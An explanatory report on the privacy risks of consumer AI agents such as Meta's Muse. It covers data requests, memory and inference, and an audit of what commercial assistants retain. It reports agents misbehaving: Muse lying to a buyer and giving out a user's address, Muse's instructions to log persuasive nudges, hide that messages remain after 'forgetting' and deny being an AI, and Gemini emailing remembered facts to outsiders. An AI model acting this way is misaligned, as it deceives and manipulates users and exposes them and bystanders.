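# Privacy risks of consumer AI agents that ask for broad access to personal data

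## What is a consumer AI agent, and why does it need personal data?

A consumer AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for an individual across apps and websites, often without step-by-step instructions. People use agents to sort their email, book travel, fill in forms and haggle over second-hand goods. Most of these tasks depend on information that people usually keep fairly private, such as inboxes, calendars, messages and bank records. The best-known agents of 2026, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, work best when users connect much of this information. Privacy researchers worry about such broad access even when the agent completes its task successfully.

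### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces answers and leaves its user to act on them. In an example from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, similarly defines agents as systems that act on their own towards complex goals, use outside tools and run with only limited or intermittent human oversight. Both products can use the same language model, but they differ in the software around it. An agent's software runs the model in a loop, as *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains.

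In outline, the loop starts when the software gives the model a block of text containing the user's goal, any notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "open this web page". Many agents also load a standing instruction file, with a name like soul.md, that sets out how the agent should behave and what it must ask about before acting. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) places that file at the centre of every serious agent. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the block of text and sends it all back to the model, which writes the next call. This repeats until the task ends or the software reaches a step that needs the user's approval.

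The key step for privacy is adding the tool's result to the text the model reads. If a mailbox search returns nine emails, the model may receive all nine, even if eight are irrelevant to the task. The model may also run somewhere other than where the data is stored. Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, an isolated computer in its cloud, which stores the user's data and logins. According to Meta's own technical account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Muse sends limited data out of that machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reporting back to the company).

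Many of the tools reach personal data through connectors, which are links that let an agent read from, and sometimes act in, another service such as an email account. Muse's connectors cover Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Spotify and Meta's own social networks, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Sheasha adds that Muse can write its own connectors for services that offer a programming interface. Where no connector exists, an agent can often use the service's website in a browser, much as a person would.

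Agents could already do some of this in July 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a system that navigated websites on its own computer and prompted the user to log in. The 2026 products are built around longer, unattended work. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse continues a long task while the app is closed and contacts the user when there is news or a decision to approve, such as an email to send or a purchase to make. Unattended work requires more data because a user who is asleep cannot answer questions, so the agent must either already have the answers or have permission to look them up. Permission here means whatever the user or the device allows the agent to read or do, either once or as a standing grant. Unattended work relies heavily on standing grants. Sheasha recalls that Meta's developers had never before given software access to their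 inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, and that this "didn't always work out as planned".

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a traveller has a flight home on Thursday evening, but a client moves a meeting to Friday morning, so the traveller messages an agent asking for a later flight. The agent would typically handle the request as follows.

1. The agent searches the inbox for the booking email, which gives the airline, the flight number, the booking reference and the fare conditions.
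2. It reads the calendar for Friday and Saturday to see when the meeting ends and what comes after it.
3. It opens the booking on the airline's website, which asks for the traveller's name and the booking reference, or for an account login. An international route may also call for a date of birth and passport details.
4. The airline sends a one-time code to the traveller's phone or inbox. The agent either reads the code itself or stops and waits for the traveller to type it in.
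5. It pays the fare difference with a payment card, then puts the new flight in the calendar.

The errand needs only one email, two days of appointments, a name, a code and a card, but the places where this information is stored contain far more. An inbox contains years of correspondence, and a calendar may list medical appointments next to the client meeting. Airlines and banks send codes to check that the account holder is present. An agent with standing access to the messages containing these codes could pass the same check on other sites, including some that let a person reset a password.

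### The products and their reach

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse reached Canada soon after, the United Kingdom in November and the European Union on 7 December. OpenAI announced dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a gradual release to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise subscribers. Instinct, a messaging-based agent for personal use, had already captivated Silicon Valley by then, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. Google offers Gemini Spark, and Elon Musk's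 X released a beta version of Grok Bot in August. Unlike these agents, OpenClaw is hosted by its users, on their own hardware or a cheap rented server. Peter Steinberger created it as an open-source project, and a foundation now looks after it. One user, an IT consultant in Bengaluru whom MK interviewed, has it track the expiry dates of groceries, summarise the previous day's Gmail and vacuum particular rooms.

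Muse has the best-documented audience. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half of launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use is lower. According to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

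Advertising accounts for some of the sign-ups. *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Meta devoted 39% of its advertising spending to Muse in the first weeks of October, and that seven-day retention among US users was 30%. Someone who loses interest after a week may well leave an inbox connected, so the privacy risk can outlast their use of the agent. This is unlikely to be rare, since Zuckerberg named linking email and calendars among the popular uses.

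### Access, collection, retention and reuse

People often confuse four things when they discuss agents and privacy. Access is what an agent could read. Collection is what it does read or copy. Retention is what stays in storage afterwards, and for how long. Reuse is the use of data for anything beyond the user's task, such as improving the company's models.

In the flight example, the agent might have access to the whole mailbox but collect only the nine emails that matched the search. It might retain a line in its agent memory saying that this traveller avoids early departures. Agent memory is the notes and profiles that an agent writes about its user and uses again in later sessions. The company would be reusing the data if it trained its next model on the conversation.

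An agent with broad access to personal data may not collect much of it, but it can collect a lot very quickly. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a user's credit card would take in the full transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

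Each of the four has its own controls, and changing a setting for one may not affect the others. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes three decisions that European users of Muse make separately: which accounts it can read for a task, whether conversations can help improve Meta's models, and whether a particular email or purchase goes ahead. Switching off model improvement does not change the agent's access to the mailbox. Approving emails one at a time controls what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the data behind a draft by the time the user sees it. Retention needs its own controls too. For example, a user of OpenAI's dots can stop them sharing memory with ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete the information an agent received earlier.

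### Exposure, data minimisation and contextual integrity

Three further ideas help in judging how much any of this matters.

A user's overall exposure has five parts: what data the agent can reach, how long it is stored, who can see it, what else it is used for, and whether the user can withdraw it. Suppose the traveller uploads a passport scan so that the agent can fill in the airline's form. The agent can now reach the scan, which may stay in its files long after the trip. The provider's rules may allow staff to open it and the company to train models on the conversation around it. Deleting the scan may not remove a passport number that the agent has copied into its notes. If the traveller had typed the number straight into the airline's form on a separate device, the airline would have received the same number and the agent would have added no exposure.

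Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. An agent asked to change a flight follows this principle if it fetches only the booking email and keeps no copy, but not if it indexes the whole mailbox. The principle sets clear limits for a narrow task like this, but much less clear ones for a product meant to help with a person's life in general, because almost any fact might prove relevant some day. Meta presents Muse as such a product, an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once.

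The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where people shared the information. A guest who tells a dinner host about a nut allergy expects the host to tell whoever is cooking, but would object if the host told an insurer. Agents make this idea harder to apply because one program works across many settings at once. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that move between personal and professional life.

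The guest in this example is a bystander, a person whose data an agent handles because someone else uses the agent. Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. Storing a friend's restriction could satisfy data minimisation, since planning the dinner requires it, and still put a health detail meant only for the host on a company's servers. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to that.

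### The puzzle

The access that makes an agent useful also creates the risk. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, had a dot help complete a document for an insurance broker. The dot found the office lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. Without the lease and the budget, it could have done little more than send the questions back. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that within a day, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a pickup, given a stranger his home address and falsely told the buyer he was there. Muse needed an address to arrange the pickup, and it used Robb's under an "always allow" permission that he had granted but misunderstood.

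Rivera compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", with both the help and the risk depending on which keys. Some errands can be done with narrower access. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet whose one-time-use cards hide the real card details, and Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. The payment step in the flight example could therefore involve almost no lasting exposure of the card. Email access is harder to narrow, because somebody or something has to look through the messages to find the booking.

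## How do agents ask for more data, and what does each request collect?

Reece Rogers reviewed Muse for the technology magazine WIRED in September 2026, under the headline "Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me". The Week's *Muse* (2026), a digest of press reviews, quotes Rogers calling the agent's ability to browse the web for a user "genuinely impressive". But Muse kept inviting its user to add data. Rogers wondered whether the agent was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping, and the longer the trial went on, the more each interaction felt like "a guise for me to upload more data about myself".

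Eli Tan tested the same app for The New York Times and called it the most useful AI app Tan had used yet. According to The Week's digest, it ordered groceries, looked up recipes and set Tan's fantasy football line-ups. It also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question and waited on hold before passing the call to Tan. For this, Tan connected bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs, Google Sheets, Ticketmaster and OpenTable, and admitted that this might be too much for some people.

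Both reviewers found that Muse could do useful work, and both noticed how much data it asked for. They disagree about whether the help required that data or was offered as a way to collect it. One way to examine this is to compare what a single data request collects with what the job needs. A data request is a suggestion or demand that the user connect an account, upload a document or share a fact.

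### How a request reaches the user

The first requests come at setup. To use Muse as Meta intends, a new user gives it access to an inbox, a calendar and smart home accounts and adds a payment card, according to Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026). Gear Live, citing TechCrunch, reports that Muse will not start without the card, so even someone who only wants recipes would have to supply one. Meta says that Muse itself cannot see payment details. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, a sceptical review for the design magazine Wallpaper*, Bell (2026) writes that Muse also needs messages and some banking and shopping accounts before it has much purpose.

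Connecting an account takes very little effort. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger who likes Muse, describes its connectors in *Meta's Amusing Muse* (Siegler, 2026). Users with a Meta login can add Facebook, Instagram and Threads with a tap. On an iPhone, Muse can also bring in the calendar, contacts, reminders, and data from the Health and Home apps, while Google's services each need only an authorisation screen. Apple's iMessage is the main omission. The effort of agreeing doesn't depend on how much data is involved, so connecting ten years of email can feel like much the same decision as connecting a short list of reminders.

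Once the agent is running, its suggestions can prompt the user to share more data. Muse has a section called Ideas, which lists things the user might ask it to do. Siegler thinks it solves a real problem, because people often can't think of what to ask a program that can do almost anything. As far as Siegler could tell, Meta keeps updating the list using general ideas, the user's chats and the services the user has connected. If that is right, each new connector makes the suggestions more specific, which gives the user a reason to add another. An idea can also implicitly request data. For example, to watch for a cheaper hotel room, the agent needs the user's booking, and the easiest place to find it is the inbox.

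The end of a task is a natural time for such a suggestion. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, observes that many people arrive with one errand to try and are left with "little more than a demo" once it is done. A company that wants them to stay has a reason to propose something else then. Rogers's complaint about "every interaction" fits this pattern, but it describes how the product felt to use. We can only infer that finishing an errand triggers a request for more data.

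Agents also message users without being asked. Meta advertises Muse's unprompted suggestions, and TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* reports that Muse has begun appearing in Instagram direct messages, offering to plan trips and meals based on the user's activity there. According to Siegler, the startup Instinct also messaged users from the start to tell them what its agent could do.

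The most detailed evidence on these messages comes from Muse's instructions, which users can open through the app's file browser. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed them and found that Meta directs Muse to infer goals that its users "have not said out loud" and to record which kinds of prompt work on each person. One example describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. Meta did not dispute the findings. The instructions therefore document that Muse messages users first and adapts its timing to each person. Nothing that Time quotes shows Muse using this technique to get users to connect accounts or upload documents, but it could easily do so by sending suggestions that require new data when the user is most likely to agree.

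### Inbox scanning

Email access has the clearest benefit of all the requests. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse look through an inbox, where it found an important message that Ulanoff had missed. Muse drafted a reply, edited it with Ulanoff, and sent it. Ulanoff calls proactivity the product's defining feature and admits that getting it took a "leap of faith" over personal data. Siegler reports similar help almost daily, including reminders about deadlines buried in messages and related emails that would have taken many minutes to find by hand.

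How much an agent reads depends on the job. Suppose a user asks when the electricity bill is due. The answer is an amount and a date. To find them, the agent might search the user's email for "electricity bill" and get fourteen messages: this month's bill, eleven older ones, an email from the landlord about splitting the cost, and one from a friend who has fallen behind on payments. The model reads at least the subject lines and opening words of all fourteen, then opens the most likely match.

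That bill will usually show the user's full name, home address, account number, electricity use, method of payment and any unpaid balance. A program that reads it can extract all of these as easily as the due date. The older bills show a year of electricity use, which can suggest how many people live in the home and which months it was empty. An unpaid balance suggests money trouble. The landlord's email may name the housemates, and the program has also read about the friend's private difficulty, though the friend has never used the program.

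An agent told to watch an inbox for bills examines more email than it would for a single search, because it has to check every new message to decide whether it is a bill. *How Dash Makes Email Proactive, Real-Time, and Reliable* (Hutchison, 2026) describes, from a builder's perspective, how Dash, a feature of an agent called Pepper, went from running twice a day to handling email in five-minute batches. In a system like that, an email from a doctor or a divorce lawyer passes through the software within minutes of arriving, even if it has nothing to do with a bill.

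Better filtering would help, but even a perfect filter that collected only bills would, over a year, gather invoices from a therapist, a receipt for a donation to a political party, a subscription to a religious magazine and a letter about overdue school fees. Bills are sensitive as a class because they show what people pay for, which includes most of the things they care about.

The job can be done with much less data. For a single bill, the user can forward the email or type in the amount and the date. For a monthly bill, most email services let users create a rule that forwards messages from one sender, so the agent could receive only the electricity company's emails. The user could also set a reminder in the phone's calendar without using an agent. Each of these takes the user a few minutes to set up, which is the kind of effort the product is meant to save.

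None of them would have helped Ulanoff, however. A person cannot forward an email they do not know they missed, and a rule for one supplier will not catch a demand from a company the user has forgotten. Finding such emails requires a broad search, which critics who treat all inbox access as excessive overlook. As a compromise, a user could let the agent search the past month of email once and then disconnect it so that it does not keep receiving new mail. Meta says users can disconnect a service whenever they like. It also lets them choose whether Muse can only read email or also send it, but that choice does not limit how much of the mailbox Muse can read.

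### Photographs of papers, receipts and meals

Users can save typing by giving an agent photographs, which it can use to turn a pile of receipts into an expenses claim, find the deadline in a letter from the council or keep a food diary. For someone with poor eyesight, or someone dealing with officials in a second language, having a letter read out and explained may be the most useful thing an agent does. Photographing a long document can also be more accurate than copying figures from it by hand when tired.

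Users have less control over what they share when they send a photo than when they type, because the photo includes everything in the frame. A model that accepts images can process all of it. The image file may also contain the time and place the photo was taken and the phone's model, unless the phone or the app removes these details first.

When an employee claims a pharmacy purchase as a work expense, the employer needs the shop, date, item and total. The receipt may also list other purchases, such as a pregnancy test or nicotine patches, along with the branch address, exact time, loyalty card number and last four digits of a bank card. The user can fold the receipt or crop the picture to show only the relevant lines. If the employer needs the whole receipt as proof, the user could upload it directly to the expenses system and give the agent only the total.

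Meal photographs reveal more as they accumulate. A single picture of lunch shows what was on the plate, and perhaps a restaurant's name or a companion's hand. A few months of pictures could indicate when the user eats and drinks, whether they keep a religious fast, and changes in diet that might accompany an illness or a pregnancy. A food diary needs only a line of text, such as "lentil soup, two slices of bread", though typing it loses some precision about portions. An athlete weighing food for a competition has a better reason to send pictures than someone who wants to eat more vegetables.

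Some of these requests are for data the agent doesn't need because the user has already saved the information somewhere it can use. In Meta's own meal-planning example, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. That task requires the recipe and perhaps the number of guests. A photograph of the fridge might improve the list slightly, but it could also show the kitchen and any medicines on the top shelf.

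### Tracking when a passport expires

Reminders about identity documents are useful because overlooking an expiry date is easy and expensive. Passports last for years, so few people remember when theirs expires, and many countries turn away travellers whose passport will expire within a few months of their arrival. An agent might offer to track the date and ask for a photograph of the passport's data page, which has the holder's picture.

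The agent needs only one date to set the reminder. If the passport expires on 12 June 2031, the user can type that date, and the agent can schedule a message for the previous September. Thousands of passports expire on any given day, so the date alone does very little to identify the passport's holder. The user could also ask for a reminder in September 2030 to "renew passport", without disclosing the expiry date.

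The photograph provides the same date and a good deal besides.

| On the data page | What it makes possible beyond the reminder |
|---|---|
| Full name and date of birth | Matching the user to records held elsewhere, and answering the security questions that many companies ask by phone |
| Passport number | Filling in travel bookings and forms that treat the number as evidence of identity |
| Nationality and, on most passports, place of birth | Guessing at immigration status or ethnic origin |
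| Photograph of the face | Finding the same person in other pictures with face recognition |
| Machine-readable lines | Copying most of the above quickly and with few errors |

The machine-readable lines are the two 44-character rows of letters, numbers and arrows at the foot of the page. They repeat the holder's name, passport number, nationality, date of birth, sex and the expiry date, and they include check digits, which are extra numbers calculated from the others so that software can detect a misreading. On many electronic passports, a border official's scanner also uses the passport number, date of birth and expiry date from these lines to unlock the chip inside. A leaked photograph gives a stranger these three details, which are supposed to be hard to get without seeing the page, but the stranger would also need to hold a reader very close to the passport to open the chip.

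When Muse called the dental insurer for Tan, it got through by giving a member ID and answering a security question, as Tan wanted. The insurer checked whether the caller could provide this information, so anyone else who obtained it might also get through.

A photograph avoids a typing error, but a single typed date is easy to check. To warn that the passport will not be valid for a trip the user has just booked, the agent needs only the expiry date, the destination and perhaps the nationality. It would need more details to fill in the renewal form, but not until the user renews, and a copy of the page sent now may sit in its files for years before then. A user who still wants to send a picture could cover the rest of the page, including the lines at the bottom, and leave only the expiry date visible.

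Other documents also contain details the agent doesn't need. A driving licence shows a home address in many countries, and a residence permit shows the terms on which someone may stay. A parent who asks for reminders about the family's passports may also hand over the faces and birth dates of children who cannot object, when a list of expiry dates labelled "child 1" and "child 2" would be enough.

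A user who refuses to give an agent a photograph of their passport may still expose it if they have already connected their inbox. People email passport scans to landlords, employers and holiday companies, and the scans stay in the sent folder. An agent searching the mailbox for the passport's expiry date could find a scan of the full page without asking for it. Judging each data request separately is therefore misleading, because accepting a broad one can expose data that the user later refuses to share.

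### Why agents ask

The most charitable explanation is that users want this kind of help. Some Pepper users had been asking for a more proactive agent since launch, and Hutchison's team switched Dash on for all users on 1 December 2026. A more proactive agent needs broader access. Siegler estimates that saving even five minutes per task adds up quickly, and thinks Muse and dots are mostly helpful rather than "creepy". These accounts are good evidence that some people value the suggestions. They are weaker evidence of how many do, because technology writers with overflowing inboxes have more to gain than most people, and Hutchison mentions requests from only part of the user base.

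Having a model read someone's email all day is expensive. Hutchison describes work that cut Dash's costs per person to about a quarter of the original figure. Meta nevertheless gives free users a large allowance. Gear Live puts it at 100 million tokens a week (tokens are the small chunks of text that models process) and describes a journalist who used 11% of it to have Muse build a 3D game, an imitation Mac and 50 versions of a theme song. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026), a product designer, attributes this generosity to Meta's advertising business, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic sell tokens while Meta sells attention, so Meta can pay for Muse for as long as it takes to win over consumers.

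Meta says that Muse does not share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its ad systems, but the company could benefit from access in other ways. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, Zuckerberg expects Muse to cover its costs eventually by taking "a very small cut" of transactions. An agent that knows about a user's bills, trips and subscriptions can suggest more transactions. Data can also improve the product or, unless the user opts out, help train Meta's models. A user who has connected six accounts will also probably find it more inconvenient to switch to a competitor.

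Muse's instructions, as Time reports them, support the view that engagement is one of the aims. Meta tells Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with its user and to notice inside jokes and shared references, none of which it needs to handle an electricity bill. Muse agents also pass on lessons, with names removed, such as when nudges are most persuasive. But a considerate human assistant would also learn when the boss prefers to hear about problems. An agent could use the same note, that someone ignores messages at breakfast and answers them at night, to interrupt less or to get the person to agree more often.

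Muse can also create busywork out of tasks that did not previously exist, according to Bell's review. Data minimisation is a real test when the user supplies the purpose, but almost any request can pass it when the agent suggests both the task and the data needed for it. A food diary, for example, does need information about food. It is then more useful to ask whether the user would have wanted the diary if the agent had not suggested it. PYMNTS also found that Muse needed detailed instructions, access to accounts and constant supervision, so a user can hand over the data and still have to do much of the errand.

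Some people's objections do not depend on the company's motives. Gruber (2026), in *I'll Wait*, says he would not let a stranger use his Mac for even a minute, and that he reaches this conclusion before considering that Meta makes Muse. He takes the same view of access to his email. Proof that Meta had only good intentions would change very little for someone with Gruber's standards, but it would matter more to people like Rogers, whose unease came from doubting whether the requests were for the user's benefit.

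On the present evidence, both explanations are probably true. Users value suggestions that depend on personal data, and Meta gains when they supply it. Instinct also prompts its users, though it lacks Meta's advertising business, which counts against advertising as the whole explanation. But a young startup has its own reasons to want people engaged, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

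An outside test could show whether agents request more data than their errands need. Researchers could create accounts with invented inboxes and documents, give each agent the same errands, and record every data request. They would supply whatever the agent asked for in half of the accounts and only the minimum in the other half, such as a typed date instead of a passport photograph. If the errands went equally well in both halves, they didn't need the extra data. The researchers could also note whether an agent stopped asking once it had the typed date or requested the photograph again a week later. They could then check Muse's activity log to see how often Muse used each connected account for something the user had wanted.

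The pattern of requests would also offer some clues about motive. If commissions were the main driver, requests should focus on spending, and the agent should ask for receipts and travel bookings much more often than for a tenancy agreement. If the aim was to collect training data, long conversations and varied documents would be valuable even when they led to no purchase. Requests designed mainly to help should follow users' stated goals and become less frequent when users ignore the requests.

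These clues would be only indirect evidence of a company's intent, because an agent can also ask for too much through careless design. The companies' own records would be the strongest evidence. Product teams commonly test two versions of a request on different groups of users and keep the one that performs better. Suppose one version leads people to connect more accounts, while with the other, the agent completes more errands using fewer connections. The version the company kept, and the target it had set for the team, would show what it wanted the request to achieve.

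## What does an agent keep and infer about its user and other people?

When a user accepts an agent's request for data to do a task, the agent may keep some of that data. A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so the software around it has to save notes and feed them back later. Most people would miss this memory if it were gone, because the agent would have to ask for their address, job and children's names every session. But memory also keeps facts after the task is done, and lets the agent combine facts the user shared months apart.

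### From a message to a profile

Companies publish little about how their agents' memory works, and designs vary, but the process usually has four steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment because it clashes with "Dad's chemo on Tuesday".

1. **Reading.** The agent reads the message, along with the calendar and any emails it needs for the task.
2. **Summarising.** During the task or some time afterwards, the software has a model pick out whatever might be useful later. The model writes a short note, such as "father having chemotherapy, Tuesdays".
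3. **Updating.** The software files the note in a profile, where it may add to older notes or replace them. If the agent already had the father's name and birthday, it now has his illness too.
4. **Retrieving.** In a later session, the software looks for notes that seem relevant to the new request and adds them to the text the model reads.

Three weeks later, the agent could use the note to keep Tuesdays free without asking. It could also mention the chemotherapy in a draft email to the user's manager, who doesn't know about it. The software has to select relevant notes, but a note can be relevant to a task and still be unsuitable for the person reading the result.

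Summaries also lose information. An agent may shorten "I sometimes think I should quit" to "wants to leave job" without recording the user's mood or the date. The user may have forgotten the remark by the time the agent acts on the note.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes persistent memory, a store of facts about the user, from chat history, which the agent searches for things said in old conversations. Some persistent memory is visible to the user as a list, and some is internal and may stay hidden. Users can ask an agent to remember something, but the agent mostly decides what to store. Earlier research cited in the paper found that users had not initiated 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory, and that 28% of entries contained personal information.

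### Putting facts together

Memory also lets an agent infer things that nobody told it. In one reported case, Muse inferred where a user's family lives from the shipping address on an Amazon order. A shipping address alone is weak evidence, because it could belong to a friend, an office or a holiday let. An agent can become more confident by combining the address with other details that are fairly harmless on their own.

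A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 30% of the second addresses people send parcels to belong to their families, so the odds that this one does are 3 to 7. The parcel's recipient has the user's surname, which is ten times as likely if the address is the family's, so the odds rise to 30 to 7, or about 81%. The user's calendar also has "lunch at Mum and Dad's" on the same day as a train ticket to that town. That is another five times as likely if the family lives there, which raises the odds to 150 to 7, or about 96%. This calculation treats the clues as independent, which real clues rarely are. A language model doesn't normally calculate the odds, but it can reach the same conclusion by reading the three items together.

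Even at 96% accuracy, about one such conclusion in 25 would be wrong, and a note that reads "parents live at 14 Mill Lane" doesn't record that uncertainty. When the note is right, it can be much more sensitive than the clues behind it. Someone who has left a violent partner may be staying with their parents, which makes the parents' address the fact they most need to protect. For another user, the same note only lets the agent send flowers or plan a Christmas trip without asking for the address again.

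Inferences are hard for users to keep track of. A user who looks back over everything they have shared will find an Amazon receipt, a calendar entry and a train ticket, but no statement of where the family lives. Deleting the receipt doesn't necessarily remove the agent's note of that inference. Asking whether each item was sensitive when the user shared it doesn't help much either, because no single item contained the sensitive fact.

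### The pages Muse writes

The best public evidence of what a consumer agent writes about people is Time's October 2026 analysis of the internal instructions for Muse, which then had about 4 million users. Each hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on the people the user has mentioned in chats, or in messages and emails that Muse has read. The pages cover how the user and each contact met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within their social group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night.

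Muse's notes on which nudges work, such as the one about short messages after 10 pm, are part of the same profile. They become more powerful when combined with the rest of it. Suppose an agent knows that a user has fallen out with a sister, wants to make up, and answers messages late in the evening. It could suggest a phone call at the right moment or an expensive present. Both suggestions use the same data, so nobody can tell from the profile which one the company prefers.

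The instructions show what Meta designed Muse to do, but not how full or accurate any one user's pages are, which presumably depends on what the user has connected. Meta's spokesperson told Time that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, including "information about others that you choose to share". The phrase "choose to share" is fairly accurate for a user who types in a friend's nut allergy, but much less so for one who connects a mailbox with ten years of correspondence and has probably forgotten most of what is in it.

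Meta deserves credit for letting users open the files and ask Muse to export a copy. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs has written that Meta wants people to be able to explore how the system works, and outsiders would know much less about Muse's memory without this access. A user can open the page on a colleague and see, for example, that Muse has confused two people called Sam. But most users probably don't know the files exist, according to Time. The other people described in the files can't open them.

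Other instructions may encourage people to confide in Muse. One reads "You are becoming someone", and in voice mode Muse must never call itself an AI or mention that it lacks emotions. People may tell a companion things they would not type into a form, and an agent with memory can keep what they confide along with what they enter in forms.

Meta says users stay in control because they can tell Muse to forget specific things. However, forgetting something does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it. Muse's instructions include "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible" and also forbid it from presenting the remaining message as something it failed to erase.

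A user who asks an agent to forget a diagnosis probably wants it gone, but the instruction keeps Muse from telling them that their message is still in the chat, which would prompt them to delete it too. Any software that rereads the chat could also write a new note from that message. The instruction may have an innocent purpose. The user wrote the message and can scroll up to see it, and someone who says "please forget about my ex" may only want Muse to stop bringing the subject up and could find an explanation of chat storage annoying. Meta could fix much of the problem by having Muse add one sentence: "I've removed my note, but your message is still in this chat."

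### Testing what agents remember

Jarin and colleagues tested what agents retain in practice, using five products with long-term memory: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They collected the data from free accounts in June and July 2026. Muse, dots and Instinct were not in the study, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

The researchers invented two people and gave them 83 kinds of personal attribute, from blood type and salary to bankruptcy, drug use and sexual preferences. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an unusual illness in a young adult, so that an agent could not easily guess them from general knowledge. A language model wrote conversations in which these people mentioned the facts while asking for everyday help, for example with an email or a budget. It added typing errors to some messages for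 realism. The two people never asked the agent to remember anything in these conversations.

Next, the researchers deleted the chat history and left the persistent memory in place. They looked at the memory list, if the product had one, asked the agent "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. They counted a fact as stored if any of these checks revealed it. In a separate test, they deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours for the deletion to take effect, and asked again.

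| Agent | Attributes stored without a request | Attributes shown in the memory list | Answers that revealed the fact after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

On average, the agents stored 49% of the attributes without being asked, including sensitive ones. ChatGPT stored every attribute about finances, life events, difficult experiences such as divorce or assault, and harmful behaviour, as well as 91% of those about health. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but kept all the financial ones.

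The second column shows how little of this a user would find by reading the agent's memory list. Asking about each attribute by name revealed 21 percentage points more, on average, than the lists did. A user who sees only a favourite food and a job title on the list could easily be wrong to conclude that the agent knows nothing about their health. Claude did best, with no gap between its list and its answers to specific questions.

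A fact counted as stored if it appeared even once, while the disclosure rate is the share of answers that revealed it. With only persistent memory left, specific questions revealed the fact 21.3% of the time on average, ranging from 10.1% for Claude to 35.0% for ChatGPT. Trickier prompts, such as ones that claimed to be urgent, averaged 14.0%, but they sometimes revealed facts that direct questions had missed. Copilot, for example, first answered that it did not have one user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a different prompt.

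Jarin and colleagues call these disclosures leakage, but many are less serious than that word suggests. The questions came from the user's own account, and an agent's memory is meant to let it recall information for its user. The answers are good evidence that the agent has the data, and they would be a leak if someone else were using the account, such as a partner on a shared laptop.

The researchers also tested whether facts could reach an outsider, using Gemini because it was the only one of the five that would send email by itself in their tests. In 31.9% of cases, Gemini emailed another person remembered facts that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. It disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. It protected identifiers such as passport numbers much better. The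 researchers describe the test as a proof of concept, and they assumed that a hostile or careless prompt had triggered the email. The test shows that an agent can leak remembered facts through its actions, but it doesn't measure how often that happens to ordinary users.

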